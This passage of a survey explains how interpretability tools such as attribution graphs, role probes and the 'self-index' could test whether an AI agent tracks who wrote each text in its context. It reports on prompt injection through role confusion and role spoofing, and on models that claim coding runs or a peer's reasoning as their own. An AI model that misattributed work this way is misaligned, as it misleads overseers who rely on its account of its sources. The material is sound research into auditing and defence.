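Later work in 2026 has mostly made the graphs easier to produce. *ADAG* (2026) presents software that traces the links, groups the parts and describes each group in words. It uses the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need a second network, but it too leaves out how the model computes its attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the graphs to trace how a model builds up the information that a probe reads, again holding attention constant.

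*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the slow work of grouping and labeling features, and tests the method on one model and a limited set of tasks. The method ignores which token each feature belongs to. This matters a lot for source tracing because a feature for outages may be active in both R and P's message. If the software merges the two occurrences, the graph no longer shows which document the analyst used.

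The graphs also get harder to handle as the text gets longer, since each token adds features and possible links. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) kept only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. The published examples mostly use short prompts, while an agent's context can hold tens of thousands of tokens. Knockout takes less compute, but testing 10 sources separately in each of 32 layers takes 320 runs, and testing combinations takes more.

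Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the short prompts they tried, and they say that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of what the model does. Part of the effect usually runs through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A graph with no path from P's message to the analyst's sentence would therefore be only weak evidence that P had no influence.

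All these methods require the model's weights, which the developers of the leading closed models don't release. Supplier A could not run them on such a model and would have to rely on the developer's account. An auditor could study an open model instead, but would learn only how that model handles R and P's message.

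## How a model represents who wrote a text

An agent can report its sources reliably only if its model keeps track of where each passage in the context came from. The harness has this information, but the model may not use it. Researchers have begun to examine models' internal states to test whether they track where text came from. So far they have mostly studied broad categories, such as whether the model wrote a text itself, rather than individual documents.

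### Role tags

*Role tags* are the labels that separate the items in a context. A set of formatting rules, called the chat template, wraps each message in markers that show where it begins and ends and which role it has. The usual roles are system instructions, user messages, the model's reasoning, its replies (the "assistant" role) and tool output. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) points out that each family of models writes the tags with different tokens. Some of these are special tokens that only the template can insert.

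A model could find the role of any passage by looking back to the last special token and reading the role next to it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer with only two layers could do this. But ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn this rule. Short requests usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools, so a model that infers the role from style will also be right nearly always.

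Tags also record how a text arrived, which isn't always the same as who wrote it:

| Text in the analyst's context | Author | Likely tag |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier in this run | The analyst | Own reasoning |
| A note it saved last month and loaded today | The analyst | Tool output |
| P's message | P | User or tool output |
| R | Whoever compiled the report | Tool output |

None of the usual roles is for peers, so P's name would appear only as ordinary text inside the message.

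### Role probes

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role a model internally assigns to a text. They trained a probe to estimate the probability of each role from the model's states at the text's tokens, excluding the role tags. A probe trained on real conversations could learn to recognize reasoning by its style, so they instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and similar material and put a copy of each inside every role's tags. Since the text is identical across roles, the probe can learn only from how the tags affect the model's states.

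They then applied the probe to a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. This table shows the average probability that the probe gave to "own reasoning" for the tokens of the model's reasoning:

| Tags around the conversation | Score as own reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| One user tag around everything | 85% |

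With correct tags, the user's questions scored 3% and the model's replies 5%, so the probe could tell the roles apart. But removing or changing the tags barely affected the reasoning's score.

Ye and colleagues repeated the tomato test with 200 conversations and four open models. When they put users' messages under a tool tag, the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" no more than 20%. Wording and sentence structure both affected the scores. In text that imitated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, replacing the phrase "The user" lowered the average score from 79% to 65%, and turning clipped sentences into standard prose lowered it to 42%. The "system" score depended on position. Untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at token 100 scored about 5%.

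A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, but these scores also predicted the model's behavior. On 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted, the ratio of the two role scores predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74. Using the number of tokens instead gave 0.59, and guessing would give 0.5. So a role tag alone can't guarantee that a model will treat outside text as coming from outside.

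### The self-index

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, used a similar design but reached a different result. They took 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as a list of the entries on a ledger page, and presented each one to 25 open-weight models from 14 developers as an assistant message, a user message and a system message. They say a model has a *self-index* if its internal states distinguish the assistant version from the other two.

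To measure this, they computed the distances between the model's states for the three versions. If D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of them, then

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

The ratio R_A is small when the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. After the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.26, so the assistant version was about four times as far from the other two as they were from each other. Li and colleagues counted a layer as carrying the mark if R_A was smaller than the matching ratios for the user and system roles in at least 80% of 75 test texts. Thirteen of the 25 models had such a layer beyond the first third of their depth.

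They also asked each model who had written the message, with "you", "the user" and "the system" as the options. A model passed if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the others. Seven models passed, and all seven had the mark. These are some of the results when the models could reason before answering:

| Model | Layers with the mark on the message text | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for other messages, at most | Passed |
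|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 97% | 0% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% | Yes |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% | Yes |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% | No |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 64 | 0% | 0% | No |

"Recognition" overstates the result in the third row, since EXAONE failed to identify most of its assistant messages as its own. GLM-4.6V-Flash had the mark in every layer and still failed, as did five other models with the mark. A model can therefore contain information about a text's role that its answers don't reflect.

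If the mark and recognition were unrelated, there would be a 0.004 chance that all seven models that passed were among the 13 with the mark. This calculation treats the models as independent, although the seven come from only five developers. The classification also depends on the layout of the conversation. Gemma-4-31B showed neither the mark nor recognition when the message opened the conversation, but showed both when the message answered a user's request. Even in that layout, no model without the mark recognized its own messages.

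The tag may not be the whole explanation, because many templates add other formatting to assistant messages, such as an empty block for reasoning. All seven models that passed the recognition test have such templates. When Li and colleagues left out the empty block for Qwen3.8-27B and had it answer without reasoning, the mark remained in only 9 of 64 layers, and the model answered "you" for 10% of assistant messages, down from 79%. With reasoning, the rate was still 63%. Two models without added formatting, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, also had the mark, but neither passed the test.

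### Removing and creating recognition

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models, testing one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then changed a state *x* as follows:

x_new = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here *y* is the state at the same place when the same text has the other role, and the columns of *B* are the eight directions. The edit is a partial form of patching that copies the values from *y* along these directions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

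Giving assistant messages the user values lowered the rate of "you" answers to 7% or less in all seven tests. Giving user messages the assistant values made the models claim some of them, but the effect varied widely. The rate rose from 0% to about 46% in gpt-oss-20b, but by only about three percentage points in GLM-5.3-Flash. The same edits along random directions changed the rate by at most 15 points. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the text's content and simple multiplication, so the edits hadn't damaged their general ability to read or calculate.

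A number-guessing game tested whether the models use the mark when nobody asks about authorship. In one message, the writer says they have chosen the secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message has the assistant tag and guess a number if it has the user tag. Removing the mark from the assistant message lowered the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as the chooser by 36 to 53 percentage points, depending on the instructions. Adding it to the user message raised the share by 56 to 72 points.

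The other results were mixed. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and another model couldn't play the game reliably enough to test. In the remaining cases, no edit moved the model the wrong way, but 5 of the 18 edits had no effect, possibly because they didn't alter the tag and a model could still read the role from it.

### Why the two studies differ

Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs the tag, while Li and colleagues found that the assigned role leaves a usable signal in about half of the models. Differences between the models can't fully explain why the findings differ, because both studies include gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and these two models show both results.

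The difference between the texts is a better explanation. Li and colleagues' descriptions contained no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions, so their style gave no clue to the role. Ye and colleagues tested texts whose style matched one role but whose tag indicated another. A model could use the tag when the style is neutral and still rely on style when the two conflict.

The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues held the text fixed and looked at what changed with the role. Ye and colleagues' role probe combines everything in a state that resembles the trace of a tag, so style can outweigh the tag without erasing its effect. In their results, moving users' messages from a user tag to a tool tag still lowered the messages' "user" scores by 3 to 12 percentage points. Their probes also identified the roles of neutral text accurately, which would be impossible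 if the tags left no trace. The claim that role boundaries don't exist inside the model is therefore too strong.

Edelman and colleagues compared the cues directly by asking models whether a passage had come from a tool. In some tests the content was misleading, and in others the formatting was. Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes when the formatting was misleading but almost never when the content was, while GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content. Qwen3.5-27B failed both kinds of test completely, and Li and colleagues found no self-index in that model. This fits the idea that a self-index helps, though it is only one model.

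Training probably determines which cues a model relies on. Edelman and colleagues built a small artificial model that learned to infer roles from content during ordinary training. Further training on misleading content made it rely on formatting instead. Similarly, Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index, while Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same architecture, does not. An auditor can't assume a result for one version of a model holds for the next.

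### Perceived and actual authorship

In the self-index study, a model's "own" message was any message with the assistant tag. The researchers had prepared all the texts, yet gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of one set of messages it had not written. This answer was reasonable, since an agent's context is normally its only record of what it wrote. But it shows that recognizing an assigned role is different from recognizing one's own writing.

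Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, came closer to testing authorship itself. They altered half of the reasoning traces they gave to four open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and told the models that a change was possible. Even when another model's reasoning had replaced the whole trace, most models detected the change only slightly better than chance. The models were also about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests they were looking for oddities in general.

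Some stronger models do better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), researchers inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences, such as its choice between two kinds of video game. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 9% to 35% of these insertions and never denied writing its own text. With a prompt designed to bring out this ability, it identified 95% of inserted reasoning. Style was also a major cue in this study. In records of coding tasks, however, some models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own, whether or not they had produced them. When asked only to continue a conversation, models almost never mentioned that an earlier reply had been replaced.

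Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a signal that depends on which model really wrote the text. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. A low value means that the model is confident. Five models read answers to the same 20 questions written by themselves and by each other, and each had the lowest average entropy on its own answers. Llama-3.1-70B showed this even when its answers were under a user tag. The effect was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with size.

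Low entropy is still weak evidence of who wrote a passage, because any text a model can predict well tends to produce it. If P runs on the same model as the analyst, that model also wrote P's message, so entropy may not distinguish the two agents at all. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that when Llama-3.1-70B reported whether someone else had written the start of its answer, it used a different mechanism, which compared the answer with a topic the model had already chosen. They didn't test agents, whose contexts mix their own text with tool output and documents.

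### What a role probe can add to a trace

Suppose P's message includes its working: "We need to compare the quarters. Four, then eight. So outages doubled." If P and the analyst share a model, this text will look much like the analyst's own reasoning, and the model may represent it as the analyst's own despite a tool tag. The analyst might then write "I compared the quarters and found that outages doubled". That sentence could be false even if it matches how the model represents the text. The analyst might also give the claim more weight, as agents did in the debate experiments when researchers labeled a peer's text as the agent's own, although those experiments changed the label but not the style.

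A high score for "own reasoning" on P's message would indicate how the model perceives the message. It would not be evidence that the analyst wrote it, and the harness's log should already show that P did. The probe is useful because it can reveal when the role the model perceives differs from the recorded one. Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens and used them to flag passages with this mismatch. In their tests, this separated passages that had misled the model from normal ones almost perfectly.

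An auditor could use such a mismatch to decide what to test next. For example, they could rewrite P's message as a plain report, keeping its tag and figures, and rerun the analyst several times. If the analyst then says "I found" less often and credits P more often, the style of the message probably contributed to the misattribution.

The probe can't show which outside source the analyst used. If R and the message from P both arrive as tool output, even a probe that read every tag correctly would give them the same label.
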